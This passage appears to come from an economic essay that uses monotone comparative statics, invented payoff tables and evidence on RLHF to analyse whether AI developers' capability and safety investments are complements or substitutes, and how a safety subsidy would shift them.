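# Complementarity between capability and safety investment within a single AI developer

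## A developer that chooses capability and safety together

Companies that develop advanced AI systems spend money on both capability and safety, and the two decisions interact. Safety work may make a stronger model easier to sell, or it may take researchers and computing power away from building one. Economists call two activities *complements* when doing more of one raises the return to doing more of the other, and *substitutes* when it lowers that return. The distinction matters for public policy because a measure aimed only at safety spending can also change how capable a system the company decides to build. Economists analyze such effects using monotone comparative statics. Comparative statics is the study of how an optimal choice changes when a parameter, such as a subsidy, changes, and the monotone version is concerned only with whether the choice rises or falls.

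### A subsidy for safety research

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a memo from a US advocacy group, proposes a 25 per cent tax credit for AI developers' spending on security research and responsible development. The credit remains a proposal. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* gives a standard economic rationale for it, which is that developers do too little of this research because the public benefits from it while the developer that pays for it may not. In Haykel's example, a fictional company spends $40 million on qualifying research, 25 per cent of which is $10 million. Haykel treats the $10 million as income exempt from tax, which would save the company only $2.1 million at the US corporate rate of 21 per cent. An ordinary credit would reduce the tax bill by the full $10 million, so each dollar of qualifying research would cost the company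 75 cents.

Governments already pay for some research of this kind directly. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a fund of the same name that opened in July 2025 with £15 million. Grants were typically £50,000 to £1 million, and companies could apply on additional terms. By the time OpenAI and Microsoft joined, £27 million was available for about 60 projects, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*.

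A government subsidy for safety research at an AI company could increase or decrease the number of capable systems the company builds. It might build more if better safety research lets it release models it would otherwise have held back, or fewer if its best engineers move from capability work to safety work. The subsidy may not reduce the risk of a serious accident, since a company that does more safety research on a much more powerful system may end up no safer than before. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which models a provider selling access to its AI model to other firms, finds that subsidies raise safety investment and profits but require public money. A regulator would also want to know how subsidies affect capability and risk, which cannot be inferred from safety spending alone.

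### What counts as capability and what counts as safety

*Capability investment*, written c, is the amount a developer puts into making its systems able to do more. It covers computing power ("compute") for training larger models, researchers who look for better training methods, and the data the models learn from. *Safety investment*, written s, is the amount it puts into making those systems less likely to cause harm. It covers compute for experiments on how models behave, researchers who study them, and data that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. It also includes the cost of testing time, counting lost sales. A month of testing before release may cost little in wages but a great deal in postponed sales.

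Both kinds of resource have been in dispute at OpenAI. The company committed 20 per cent of its compute to a new safety team in 2023 and disbanded the team less than a year later. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, OpenAI staff reportedly rushed the safety evaluations of the GPT-4o model in 2024 to protect a lead over competitors.

Some spending, such as compute used to serve customers, is neither c nor s. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that spends 50 per cent of its compute on capability research, 5 per cent on safety research and 45 per cent on serving customers. Gan assumes these shares for a scenario and did not measure them at a real company.

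Other spending could count as either capability or safety investment. The best-known example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict these preferences, then adjusts the first model so that the second scores its answers highly. This makes the model safer if the raters prefer a refusal to instructions for making a weapon. It also makes the model more useful, which customers will pay for, if they prefer a clear and correct answer to a muddled one. The proposed US credit's list of qualifying research is similarly ambiguous, since "human-AI collaboration" could describe ordinary product development.

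A developer can still record the cost of alignment training under s and treat any resulting gain in capability as a *spillover*, a direct effect of one investment on the other's output. If $1 million of alignment training improves capability as much as $200,000 of capability work would have, the spillover is worth $200,000. The opposite case is an *alignment tax*, which is the capability a developer gives up or the cost it incurs to make a system aligned. The tax is negative when alignment work improves capability.

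### The payoff

The developer's *payoff*, π(c, s; t), is whatever it is trying to maximise, as a function of its two investments and a policy parameter t. The semicolon separates what the company chooses from what it takes as given. In the simplest case the payoff is profit. It can also include harm from accidents, but only the harm that the company itself bears or cares about. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), for example, each developer's payoff is a prize, collected only if it wins a race and no disaster happens, minus its own loss from a disaster and its spending on compute. The policy parameter is the price of compute. It could instead be a subsidy rate or, as in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a legal minimum for safety investment. A minimum rules out some of the company's options but need not change the payoff from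 the rest.

An invented company, A, shows how the two choices can interact. It can spend $100 million or $200 million on capability, and $20 million or $40 million on safety. Its customers are banks and hospitals, which make heavy use of a strong model once they trust it. These are its payoffs without any subsidy, in millions of dollars:

| Company A | Low safety (s = 20) | High safety (s = 40) | Change from more safety |
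|---|---|---|---|
| Low capability (c = 100) | 50 | 44 | −6 |
| High capability (c = 200) | 48 | 47 | −1 |

The extra $20 million of safety spending loses money with either model. It brings in $14 million with a weak model, a loss of $6 million, and $19 million with a strong model, a loss of $1 million. The difference is −1 − (−6) = +5, and because it is positive, c and s are complements. The effect of more capability gives the same answer, since it changes the payoff by −2 when safety is low and by +3 when safety is high. Yu (2024), in *Nash equilibria of games with generalized complementarities*, uses Paul Samuelson's example of tea and lemon, where more of both is worth more than the sum of what each would add alone. Similarly, Company A loses $3 million by raising both investments, less than the $8 million total of raising capability alone ($2 million) and safety alone ($6 million).

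Company B has the same options but sells in a market where releasing early matters a lot. Extra safety work delays its release, and the company loses more sales from the delay when its model is stronger.

| Company B | Low safety (s = 20) | High safety (s = 40) | Change from more safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low capability (c = 100) | 48 | 47 | −1 |
| High capability (c = 200) | 50 | 44 | −6 |

Here the difference of differences is −6 − (−1) = −5, so c and s are substitutes.

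Now let the government pay a quarter of all safety spending. Both companies gain $5 million if they spend 20 on safety and $10 million if they spend 40. Company A used to do best with low capability and low safety, for a payoff of 50. Its best option is now high capability and high safety, which yields 57. The subsidy has not made capability work a cent cheaper, and yet the company doubles it. Company B used to prefer high capability and low safety, also for 50, and now does best with low capability and high safety, at 57. The same subsidy has halved its capability investment. (The US proposal would pay only developers that spend more on safety than in the previous year. With that condition the company gets nothing for staying at 20, and both end up in the same place as before.)

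The effect on risk depends on ρ, the probability of a serious accident, which rises with c and falls with s. Company B has cut capability and added safety, so its risk must fall. Company A has doubled both. Suppose its ρ starts at 5 per cent. If ρ is proportional to c/s, it stays at 5 per cent, but if it is proportional to c²/s, it rises to 10 per cent. Economists use the term *risk compensation* when someone does more of a dangerous activity because safety has improved, and Company A is an example.

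Real developers choose from a range of amounts, so a table with only two levels each of capability and safety spending can mislead. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, recommend two-point choices as convenient but warn that an option left out of the table might overturn the result. When c and s vary smoothly, the *marginal return* to capability, π_c, is what one more unit of c adds to the payoff. The *cross-effect*, π_cs, is how much one more unit of s changes that marginal return. It is positive for complements and negative for substitutes. Company A's figures give a rough average for the cross-effect. An extra $1 million of capability loses the company about $20,000 when s is 20 and earns it about $30,000 when s is 40. That is a rise of $50,000 over $20 million of safety spending, so each extra million of safety adds about $2,500 to the return on a million of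 capability.

In theory, investing in capability can raise or lower the return on investing in safety, and the model of Jensen and colleagues includes both effects. Safety protects the prize, so it is worth more when the prize is bigger. Cutting the chance of disaster by five percentage points is worth $5 million when $100 million is at stake and $10 million when $200 million is. This effect makes capability and safety complements. But the model also allows for stronger systems to be harder to make safe, so that the same safety compute produces less safety as performance rises, which can work against complementarity.

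### Lattices, supermodularity and increasing differences

The general theory replaces the two-by-two table with a *product lattice*, the set of all combinations of several ordered choices. One combination counts as higher than another if it is at least as high in every choice. Many pairs cannot be ranked this way. For example, spending 200 on capability and 20 on safety, written (200, 20), is neither higher nor lower than (100, 40). Such a pair still has a coordinate-by-coordinate maximum, here (200, 40), and minimum, (100, 20).

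A payoff is *supermodular* if raising one choice never lowers the return to raising another. Formally, for any two combinations of choices, the payoff from taking the higher level of each choice plus the payoff from taking the lower level of each must be at least the sum of the payoffs from the two original combinations. Company A's payoffs meet this condition, since 47 + 50 = 97 is more than 48 + 44 = 92, but Company B's do not, since its sums are 92 and 97. For smooth payoffs, the condition is that every cross-effect is zero or positive. Milgrom and Roberts point out that the definition relies only on order, so it does not require smooth payoffs or divisible choices. It also applies to a decision on whether to hire an outside testing firm.

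A developer's feasible set can force it to choose between high capability and high safety, whatever its payoff. A feasible set is a *sublattice* if, for any two of its points, it also contains their componentwise maximum and minimum. A company that can spend at most $220 million in total can afford (200, 20) and (100, 40) but not their maximum, (200, 40), so its feasible set is not a sublattice.

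Supermodularity describes how the company's choices interact, not how policy affects them. A payoff has *increasing differences* in the choices and the policy parameter if the return to raising a choice does not fall as the parameter rises. The 25 per cent credit meets this condition at both companies because it adds $5 million to the return from raising safety spending from $20 million to $40 million and does not change the direct return to capability. Company B's payoff therefore has increasing differences even though it is not supermodular.

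The term *strategic complements* describes a different relationship, in which a bolder move by one firm raises another firm's marginal profit. Yu lists this separately from supermodularity in a player's own strategy. Companies A and B have no rivals in the examples above, so "complements" and "substitutes" there describe how each company's own two investments affect each other.

### An argument in four premises

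These definitions lend themselves to a sceptical argument about safety policy, the last of whose premises doubles as its conclusion.

1. Monotone predictions for a developer with several choices need those choices to be complements.
2. RLHF and similar alignment work raises capability.
3. That breaks the complementarity between capability and safety.
4. So the effects of safety policy have no definite sign.

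The first premise draws on a theorem of Donald Topkis, in which supermodularity and increasing differences together ensure that the best choices do not fall as the parameter rises. An example in Sarver (2023), in *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes*, shows what can happen without supermodularity. With c and s for the two choices, the payoff is

π(c, s; t) = 3tc + (2 + t)s − (c + s)² − c² − s².

Each unit of t adds 3 to the marginal return to c and 1 to the marginal return to s. Each unit of c lowers the marginal return to s by 2, and vice versa. When t goes from 1 to 2, the best c rises from 0.5 to about 1.33, but the best s falls from 0.5 to about 0.33 because the increase in c lowers the marginal return to s by more than the increase in t raises it.

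The second premise is an empirical claim about particular training methods. Gan accepts that safety research can advance capability and includes this possibility in some versions of the model, but evidence on RLHF has to come from experiments.

The third premise rests on the idea that a company which gets capability from its alignment work has less need to buy it separately, which would make its alignment and capability budgets substitutes. In the terms above, this means inferring a negative cross-effect from a positive spillover. The spillover is how much capability a unit of safety work delivers, which is different from the cross-effect, or how that unit changes the return to the next unit of capability investment.

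The fourth premise combines separate claims about safety investment, capability investment and risk. The effect on any one of these could have a definite sign while the effects on the others do not. For example, the credit raised safety spending at both Company A and Company B, but it raised capability spending at one and lowered it at the other.

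## What must hold for a policy to push both choices the same way

In the invented examples above, the same subsidy led Company A to invest more in both safety and capability, but led Company B to invest more in safety and less in capability. A theorem Donald Topkis published in 1978 gives conditions that rule out Company B's response.

### Topkis's theorem

A higher t means a stronger policy. The theorem requires the three properties defined earlier: a feasible set that is a sublattice, a payoff that is supermodular in c and s, and increasing differences in the two choices and t. If these hold, and the developer has a single best combination of c and s at each level of t, then a rise in t raises each of c and s or leaves it unchanged. If several combinations tie for best, the result applies to any best combination from before the rise paired with any from after it. The larger c and larger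 s from the pair form a best combination after the rise, and the smaller c and smaller s form a best combination before it.

The condition on the feasible set is mild when the company sets each budget separately. Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2024), in *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle*, include boxes, grids and some sets bounded by a sloping line among their examples of sublattices. A rule that safety spending must be at least a fifth of capability spending gives a sublattice of the last kind. A cap on total spending, like the $220 million one above, does not give a sublattice. Che, Kim and Kojima (2019, revised March 2026), in *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices*, generalize the theory by replacing the lattice with a looser structure, but they still require any two options to have a feasible option above both, which the cap prevents.

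To prove this, suppose a policy moved a company from (100, 40) to (200, 20), and each pair was the company's single best choice at the time.

1. Before the policy, (100, 40) beat (100, 20), so extra safety paid when capability was low.
2. By supermodularity, extra safety must also have paid when capability was high, so (200, 40) beat (200, 20).
3. By increasing differences, the policy cannot have lowered the return to that extra safety, so (200, 40) still beats (200, 20) once the policy is in place.
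4. The company therefore had a better option than (200, 20), which contradicts the assumption that it chose the best one.

For the general case, write x₀ for a best combination at t and x₁ for a best combination at a higher level t′. Let M be their coordinate-by-coordinate maximum and m their minimum. Then

0 ≤ π(x₀; t) − π(m; t) ≤ π(M; t) − π(x₁; t) ≤ π(M; t′) − π(x₁; t′) ≤ 0.

The first and last inequalities hold because x₀ is a best choice at t and x₁ is a best choice at t′. The second follows from supermodularity and the third from increasing differences. The chain begins and ends at zero, so every term in it is zero and M is as good as x₁ at t′. If x₁ is the only best choice at t′, then M equals x₁, so x₁ is at least as high as x₀ in both coordinates. Sarver gives this proof, which uses no derivatives and does not assume diminishing returns.

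### The formulas for two smooth choices

When c and s vary smoothly, calculus also gives the size of each response. At an optimum away from the edges of the feasible set, one more unit of either investment adds nothing to the payoff, so π_c = 0 and π_s = 0. Suppose a small rise in t adds a to the marginal return to capability and b to the marginal return to safety, per unit of t. The developer adjusts c and s until both marginal returns are back at zero:

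π_cc · dc/dt + π_cs · ds/dt + a = 0

π_cs · dc/dt + π_ss · ds/dt + b = 0

Here π_cc is the rate at which the marginal return to capability changes as c itself grows, and π_ss is the same for safety. Both are negative if returns diminish. The solution is

dc/dt = (π_cs · b − π_ss · a) / D

ds/dt = (π_cs · a − π_cc · b) / D

where D = π_cc · π_ss − π_cs². D is positive at a well-behaved maximum. If it were negative, the developer could gain by changing c and s together, even though it could not gain by changing either alone.

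A subsidy on safety alone has a = 0 and, if t is the payment per unit of safety, b = 1. The formulas reduce to

dc/dt = π_cs / D and ds/dt = −π_cc / D.

The sign of the cross-effect therefore determines whether capability rises or falls, but safety rises either way. If π_cc = π_ss = −2 and π_cs = 1, then D = 4 − 1 = 3, and a one-unit rise in the subsidy raises safety by 2/3 and capability by 1/3. If π_cs is −1 instead, D and the rise in safety are unchanged, but capability falls by 1/3.

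With c held fixed, safety would rise by only 1/2 in both cases. Adjusting capability adds the remaining 1/6. Extra safety raises capability when the two are complements and lowers it when they are substitutes, and either change raises the return to safety further. A firm therefore responds more strongly once it can adjust everything, which economists call the Le Chatelier principle. A developer can probably expand a safety team sooner than it can change a long contract for computing power, so the first year of a subsidy may show only part of its effect.

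The principle can fail for large changes. Sarver repeats an example from Milgrom and Roberts in which a higher wage makes a firm cut its labour from 2 units to 0 while its capital is fixed, but only to 1 once it can add capital. The direction of Topkis's prediction is more robust. Dekel and colleagues prove that it holds for nearly any adjustment cost, as long as cancelling all of a firm's planned increases, or all of its planned cuts, never raises that cost.

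Substitutes can give equally definite predictions. *Lecture 6*, microeconomics notes from the University of Wisconsin, shows this for a firm that uses capital and labour. If the two are substitutes, labour and *minus* capital are complements, so Topkis's theorem applies to that pair. A rise in the price of capital then makes the firm use less capital and more labour. Likewise, when a developer's c and s are substitutes, a subsidy on s alone raises safety and lowers capability. This method does not work for a policy that raises the direct returns to both c and s, because such a policy raises the return to c but lowers the return to *minus* s.

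### A subsidy on safety cannot lower safety investment

The rise in safety in these examples follows from a *revealed preference* argument, which uses only the fact that a developer chose one option when another was available. The result therefore does not depend on smooth payoffs or on the particular numbers.

Suppose the government pays r for each unit of safety and later raises the rate to r′. The developer chooses (c₀, s₀) at the old rate and (c₁, s₁) at the new one. Each choice was at least as good as the other at the time:

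π(c₀, s₀) + r·s₀ ≥ π(c₁, s₁) + r·s₁

π(c₁, s₁) + r′·s₁ ≥ π(c₀, s₀) + r′·s₀

Adding the two lines cancels the π terms and leaves

(r′ − r)(s₁ − s₀) ≥ 0.

Since r′ is higher than r, s₁ cannot be lower than s₀. If the developer chose a safety level below s₀ at r′, it would have had even more reason to choose that level at r, where it would have given up less subsidy.

This result doesn't require c and s to be complements or the feasible set to be a sublattice, so it also holds under a fixed budget. Sarver similarly concludes that a price-taking firm's output never falls when the price of its product rises, whatever its technology. The method is to find the best use of inputs for each level of output, which leaves only output to choose. For an AI developer, one would find the best c for each s and then study the choice of s alone.

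This limits the first premise of the sceptical argument, that monotone predictions for a developer with several choices require those choices to be complements. Predicting how a policy affects the investment it pays for does not require complementarity. By the same reasoning, a tax on each unit of capability investment cannot raise that investment. Complementarity matters for predicting how a policy affects the *other* investment, and for predicting the effects of policies that change the direct returns to both.

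The result covers whatever spending the government subsidizes, so the spending that cannot fall includes any product development that a company relabels as safety research. The result also assumes that the developer's payoff, apart from the subsidy, is the same at both subsidy rates.

### A policy that raises both returns

Safety investment can fall when a policy rewards capability as well. Suppose cheaper computing power raises the direct return to capability by 3 and the direct return to safety by 1, because capability work uses more of it. With π_cc = π_ss = −2 and π_cs = −1, the formulas give

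dc/dt = (−1 + 6) / 3 = 5/3

ds/dt = (−3 + 2) / 3 = −1/3.

The policy has made safety work more rewarding, yet the developer does less of it. This is Sarver's earlier example with the second derivatives halved.

Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, divide such a response into a direct effect, which is how each choice would change if the other stayed fixed, and an indirect effect, which comes from the two choices affecting each other. The direct effect here is +1.5 for capability and +0.5 for safety. To follow the indirect effect, Sarver imagines two managers with the same goal, one for each choice, each responding to the other's choice in the previous period. The safety manager sees capability up by 1.5 and lowers safety to 0.25 below its original level. The capability manager sees safety up by 0.5 and cuts the increase in capability to 1.25. The adjustments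 continue up and down and settle at +1.67 for capability and −0.33 for safety, whereas with complements every round would have pushed both choices up.

The table applies the formulas to four cross-effects, with π_cc = π_ss = −2 throughout. Each entry is the change in investment per unit of policy.

| Cross-effect π_cs | Safety subsidy: capability | Safety subsidy: safety | Raises both returns: capability | Raises both returns: safety |
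|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +0.33 | +0.67 | +2.33 | +1.67 |
| 0 | 0 | +0.50 | +1.50 | +0.50 |
| −0.5 | −0.13 | +0.53 | +1.47 | +0.13 |
| −1 | −0.33 | +0.67 | +1.67 | −0.33 |

Under the broader policy, safety investment falls only when the cross-effect is below −2/3. At −0.5, for example, both investments still rise. The threshold depends on how unevenly the policy rewards the two activities. If the policy raised both direct returns by 1, safety investment would rise at every cross-effect in the table.

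Capability and safety cannot both fall if the policy has increasing differences and the developer has a single best choice each time. Suppose a developer moved from (200, 40) to (100, 20) as t rose. It preferred (200, 40) before the change, and the policy has not lowered the return to going from the lower pair to the higher one, so the developer must still prefer (200, 40), which contradicts the move. This argument requires neither supermodularity nor a sublattice, since it compares only the two chosen points. Without complementarity, a policy that favours both investments may lower one, but then it must raise the other.

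### When complementarity is necessary

Milgrom and Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, derive a necessary and sufficient condition for best choices to rise. The first part, *quasisupermodularity*, is a weaker form of supermodularity that depends only on whether a change is beneficial, not on how much. For an AI developer, if high capability is better than low when safety is low, it must also be better when safety is high, and the same must hold with the roles reversed. The second part, *single crossing*, is a similar condition on the policy. If moving to a higher combination of capability and safety benefits the developer under a weak policy, it must also do so under a stronger one.

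The two parts together are necessary and sufficient for a demanding prediction, that best choices never fall when t rises *or when the feasible set shifts upwards*, whatever the feasible sets are. In Amir and Rietzke's restatement of the theorem, quasisupermodularity is necessary because the prediction covers shifts in the feasible set.

A safety mandate is one such shift. Suppose a company at first has only the low-safety option, s = 20, and a regulator then requires s = 40. Company B chooses high capability before the mandate (a payoff of 50, versus 48 for low capability) and low capability after it (47, versus 44 for high capability). Its capability investment falls even though its feasible set has moved up. Company A switches from low capability to high. Sarver proves necessity by constructing a pair of feasible sets like this one for any payoff that is not quasisupermodular.

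Quasisupermodularity is a weaker condition than supermodularity, but a payoff that meets only the weaker condition can stop meeting it when prices change. Take another invented company, for which high capability adds $10 million to the payoff when safety is low and $5 million when safety is high. Extra safety loses money at either capability level. The two investments are substitutes, yet the mandate doesn't change the company's choice of capability, because high capability is profitable at both safety levels. Now suppose more expensive computing power adds $7 million to the cost of high capability. High capability then gains $3 million with low safety and loses $2 million with high safety, so the same mandate makes the company cut capability.

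For this reason, full supermodularity is the right condition for a prediction that must hold at all prices. Shannon and Milgrom also prove that a payoff stays quasisupermodular when any linear price or subsidy is added to each choice if and only if it is supermodular. Sarver proves the matching result for policy parameters when there is a single choice, where increasing differences is necessary if the prediction must hold at every linear price.

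Company B's table shows how a safety subsidy can lower capability. Suppose the company receives $0.5 million for choosing high capability and $3.5 million for choosing high safety. High capability with low safety is then worth $50.5 million, as is low capability with high safety, while the other two options are worth $48 million each. One more dollar for high safety is enough to move the company from high capability to low. Similar payments, or taxes where needed, can produce this tie in any two-by-two table where c and s are substitutes, so every such table has some prices at which a tiny safety subsidy lowers capability. For smooth payoffs with diminishing returns in every direction, the same holds wherever the cross-effect is negative, because suitable prices can make any interior point the optimum.

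A regulator may need much less than this if it only wants to know how one developer will respond to one policy at today's prices. In one case in the table of formulas above, both investments rise even though they are substitutes. Amir and Rietzke relax the condition for comparisons between just two regimes. Neither regime's own payoff has to be quasisupermodular, as long as some payoff with incentives between the two is. In one of their examples, a monopolist chooses its output and its research spending. If the payoff without any policy is quasisupermodular, both choices are at least as high under a research subsidy as under a tax on emissions that rise with output. If we replace output with capability and research with safety, the same reasoning applies to a safety subsidy and a tax on capability.

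### Race models with a single choice

This problem does not arise in several well-known models of AI competition, because each developer in them makes only one choice. In Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's 2016 race model, each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes this model and adds a policy to it.

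If a developer chooses only one variable, its payoff is always supermodular in that variable. The maximum of any two values is one of them and the minimum is the other, so the two sides of the defining inequality are equal. Topkis's theorem then requires only increasing differences. In a race, however, the final outcome also depends on how rivals respond to each other.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. Δ is the leader's capability advantage over the second team, and e, or *enmity*, is how bad a rival's win is for a team, as a share of how bad a disaster would be. If Δ is 0.2 and e is 0.5, the winner chooses safety of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Bova and colleagues study a policy called a *windfall clause*, in which developers commit to donate part of any extremely large profits. If the winner donates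 half, and every team values the donations as much as winning the money itself, effective enmity falls to 0.25, the winner's safety doubles to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent.

The model's assumptions determine how the policy affects capability. The model fixes each team's underlying capability and subtracts one unit from its score for each unit of safety, so making a team safer always slows it down. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety, so extra safety always reduces risk. If developers also chose how much to invest in capability, predicting either result would require an assumption about how investing in capability or safety changes the return on the other.

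## Why a spillover from safety to capability need not make them complements

When alignment work improves capability, as RLHF may, the spillover is a direct effect on capability, separate from the cross-effect that determines whether capability and safety are complements or substitutes. It therefore does not follow that they are substitutes, as the third premise of the sceptical argument assumes, or that they are complements because they help each other.

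Some notation keeps the two apart. Let C be *usable capability*, meaning what customers can actually get the finished system to do, and let R(C) be the revenue it brings in. Both investments may raise C. The payoff is

π(c, s) = R(C) + V(s) − c − s,

where V(s) is everything else the developer gains from safety, such as fewer lawsuits. Differentiating by c and then by s gives

π_cs = R′·C_cs + R″·C_c·C_s.

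R′ is the marginal revenue from usable capability, and R″ is the rate at which it changes as usable capability grows. C_c is the usable capability that one more unit of capability investment adds, and C_s, the spillover, is the amount that one more unit of safety investment adds. C_cs is how much one more unit of safety investment changes C_c. A positive spillover means only that C_s is positive, and the sign of the cross-effect also depends on R″ and C_cs.

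### One spillover, two signs

In the simplest case the spillover is additive:

C = c + λs.

The size of the spillover is λ, which was 0.2 in the earlier example of alignment training. Since C_cs is zero, the cross-effect is λR″(C). If returns to capability are diminishing, R″ is negative and the two investments are substitutes, as the third premise implies. With increasing returns, they are complements. A larger λ makes either effect stronger.

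Some versions of Gan's compute model include an additive spillover from safety to capability. In these versions, the pace of capability research depends on the square root of x + 0.2s, where x and s are the shares of compute that go to capability and safety research. Suppose a laboratory starts with Gan's values, 50 per cent for capability and 5 per cent for safety, and moves ten percentage points of its compute from serving customers to safety research. Capability research speeds up by about 1.9 per cent, but the gain in speed from one more point of capability compute falls by about 1.9 per cent, so the two kinds of compute are substitutes in producing research speed. Gan's laboratory has no private objective, so the model cannot show whether they are also substitutes in a company's payoff.

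In a multiplicative spillover, safety work instead raises the amount of usable capability that each unit of capability investment yields:

C = c·g(s), where g rises with s.

The cross-effect is now

π_cs = g′(s)·R′(C)·(1 − r), with r = −C·R″/R′.

r is the percentage by which marginal revenue falls when usable capability rises by 1 per cent. If extra safety work raises g by 1 per cent, each unit of capability investment yields 1 per cent more usable capability, but each extra unit of usable capability earns r per cent less. The first change is larger when r is below 1, so c and s are complements in that case. They are substitutes when r is above 1. When R is the logarithm of C, r is 1 and the cross-effect is zero.

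If R = √C, returns diminish, so an additive spillover makes c and s substitutes, but a multiplicative spillover makes them complements because r is only 0.5. The table shows two invented developers, each with revenue of $20√C million. A subsidy leads each to raise safety spending from $20 million to $40 million.

| | Additive: C = c + 0.2s | Multiplicative: C = c·g(s) |
|---|---|---|
| Usable capability at first | 96 + 4 = 100 | 100 × 1.00 = 100 |
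| After the rise in s, with c unchanged | 96 + 8 = 104 | 100 × 1.04 = 104 |
| Extra revenue from the spillover | $3.96 million | $3.96 million |
| Revenue from the next $1 million of capability investment | falls from $1.00 million to $0.98 million | rises from $1.00 million to $1.02 million |
| Best capability investment after the rise | $92 million | $104 million |
| Usable capability after that adjustment | 100 | 108.2 |

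The alignment work improves both developers' systems by the same amount, but one developer cuts its capability budget and the other raises it, so an observer could not tell from the improvement alone which developer would do which.

The additive developer cuts capability investment by $4 million, exactly the amount the spillover replaces. Its system ends up as capable as before, so a regulator who looked only at the capability budget would wrongly conclude that development had slowed. Risk still falls, because safety spending has doubled. The multiplicative developer's system becomes about 8 per cent more capable, and the effect on risk depends on how much danger the extra capability adds.

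### How quickly revenue levels off

Customers' response to prices gives a rough idea of r. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimate short-run price elasticities just above one for language models, meaning that a 1 per cent price cut raises use by slightly more than 1 per cent, though they call the estimates preliminary. Gan shows that if the value of AI services is a power of their quantity and customers pay the marginal value, r is 1 divided by the elasticity, so an elasticity of 1.1 means r is about 0.91. Gan also treats a better model as equivalent to more service, so the same r applies to capability. A multiplicative spillover would then make c and s complements, though only weakly. Gan warns that longer-run responses to price may be larger, which would lower r and strengthen the complementarity. An additive spillover would still make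 them substitutes.

A single developer's revenue also depends on what its rivals sell. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. A leading model version lost half its share of revenue within about twelve weeks of its launch period. Four fifths of the share that versions lost went to newer versions from other firms. The ten largest versions earned 88 per cent of paid revenue in a typical week. In a market like this, a small improvement can win many customers from rivals, so revenue may rise faster than capability over some range.

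A simple demand curve shows how far that range might extend. Suppose a developer's odds of winning a customer are proportional to C^b, with rivals' models held fixed. This is a form of the logit demand that Zhang and colleagues use, with customers responding to the logarithm of C. If q is the developer's market share, then

r = 1 − b(1 − 2q).

A larger b means customers switch more readily to the stronger model. With b = 2, a developer with 10 per cent of the market has r = −0.6, so its returns are increasing, and c and s are complements under either kind of spillover. At a share of 40 per cent, r is 0.6, and c and s are complements only if the spillover is multiplicative. At 60 per cent, r is 1.4, and they are substitutes under either kind. For any positive b, a multiplicative spillover makes c and s complements when the developer has less than half the market. An additive spillover does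 so only when the share is below (1 − 1/b)/2, which is 25 per cent when b is 2, and never does so when b is 1 or less.

In a winner-take-most market, therefore, firms face increasing returns while they compete to win, and the winner faces diminishing returns afterwards. Korinek and Vipra, in *Concentrating Intelligence*, find large economies of scale in building the most advanced models and see a risk that the market will tip towards a few firms. It does not seem to have tipped yet. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains and industrial policy, the market for frontier models is fragmented when measured by usage, although the usage figures come from a single platform at one point in time. Demirer and colleagues find that no single model dominates across uses.

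Low market shares are not enough for increasing returns if b is small, and b depends partly on how much extra spending raises capability. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the capability gained from additional compute shrinks so much that even companies that scale much faster than others will eventually have little advantage. If they are right, b falls over time, and an additive spillover becomes more likely to make safety and capability substitutes.

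### Which form describes RLHF

RLHF comes after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The additive form fits if RLHF is a separate source of capability, teaching skills that the model could otherwise have learned through more pretraining. The multiplicative form fits if RLHF mainly gets the model to use skills it already has, because a model that has learned more in pretraining has more to gain from RLHF. Which form fits is a separate question from how much capability RLHF adds or removes on average.

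In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how pretraining and later reinforcement learning interact. They pretrained small models on records of human chess games, fine-tuned them on examples of worked-out moves, and then rewarded them for solving chess puzzles. They tried 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. The two inputs interacted positively, in that each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute improved scores more when the models had been pretrained on more data. The interaction was weaker on easy puzzles, where the stronger models were already close to the maximum score. A billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

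Shen and colleagues also looked at which moves the training made more likely. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred, which is close to making existing skill usable. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had given a probability below 5 per cent, and sometimes reinforced wrong ones. So how well the method fits each of the two forms may depend on the difficulty of the task. However, their training rewarded correct solutions, whereas RLHF rewards answers that people prefer.

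For RLHF itself, however, the evidence suggests that larger models gain less. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained language models of different sizes against the same *reward model*, a second model that predicts people's preferences. The average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4 per cent for the model with 9 billion parameters to 1.9 per cent for the one with 200 billion. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) had already treated it as expected that larger models have less to gain from training against the same reward model.

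But a developer that builds a larger model can also replace its reward model. Hou and colleagues suggest that inaccurate rewards may limit the gains, and they found that a larger reward model usually improved results on reasoning tasks. Their experiment measures the interaction while holding one part of safety investment, the reward model, fixed. If the developer improves the reward model too, the interaction may be less negative, or even positive.

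There is a further difficulty in reading a cross-effect off a test score. *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning* (2024) compares two formulas for a model's *loss*, a measure of prediction error, after fine-tuning on translation or summarization. One formula adds separate terms for model size and fine-tuning data, and the other multiplies them:

loss = E + K / (X^m·D^n).

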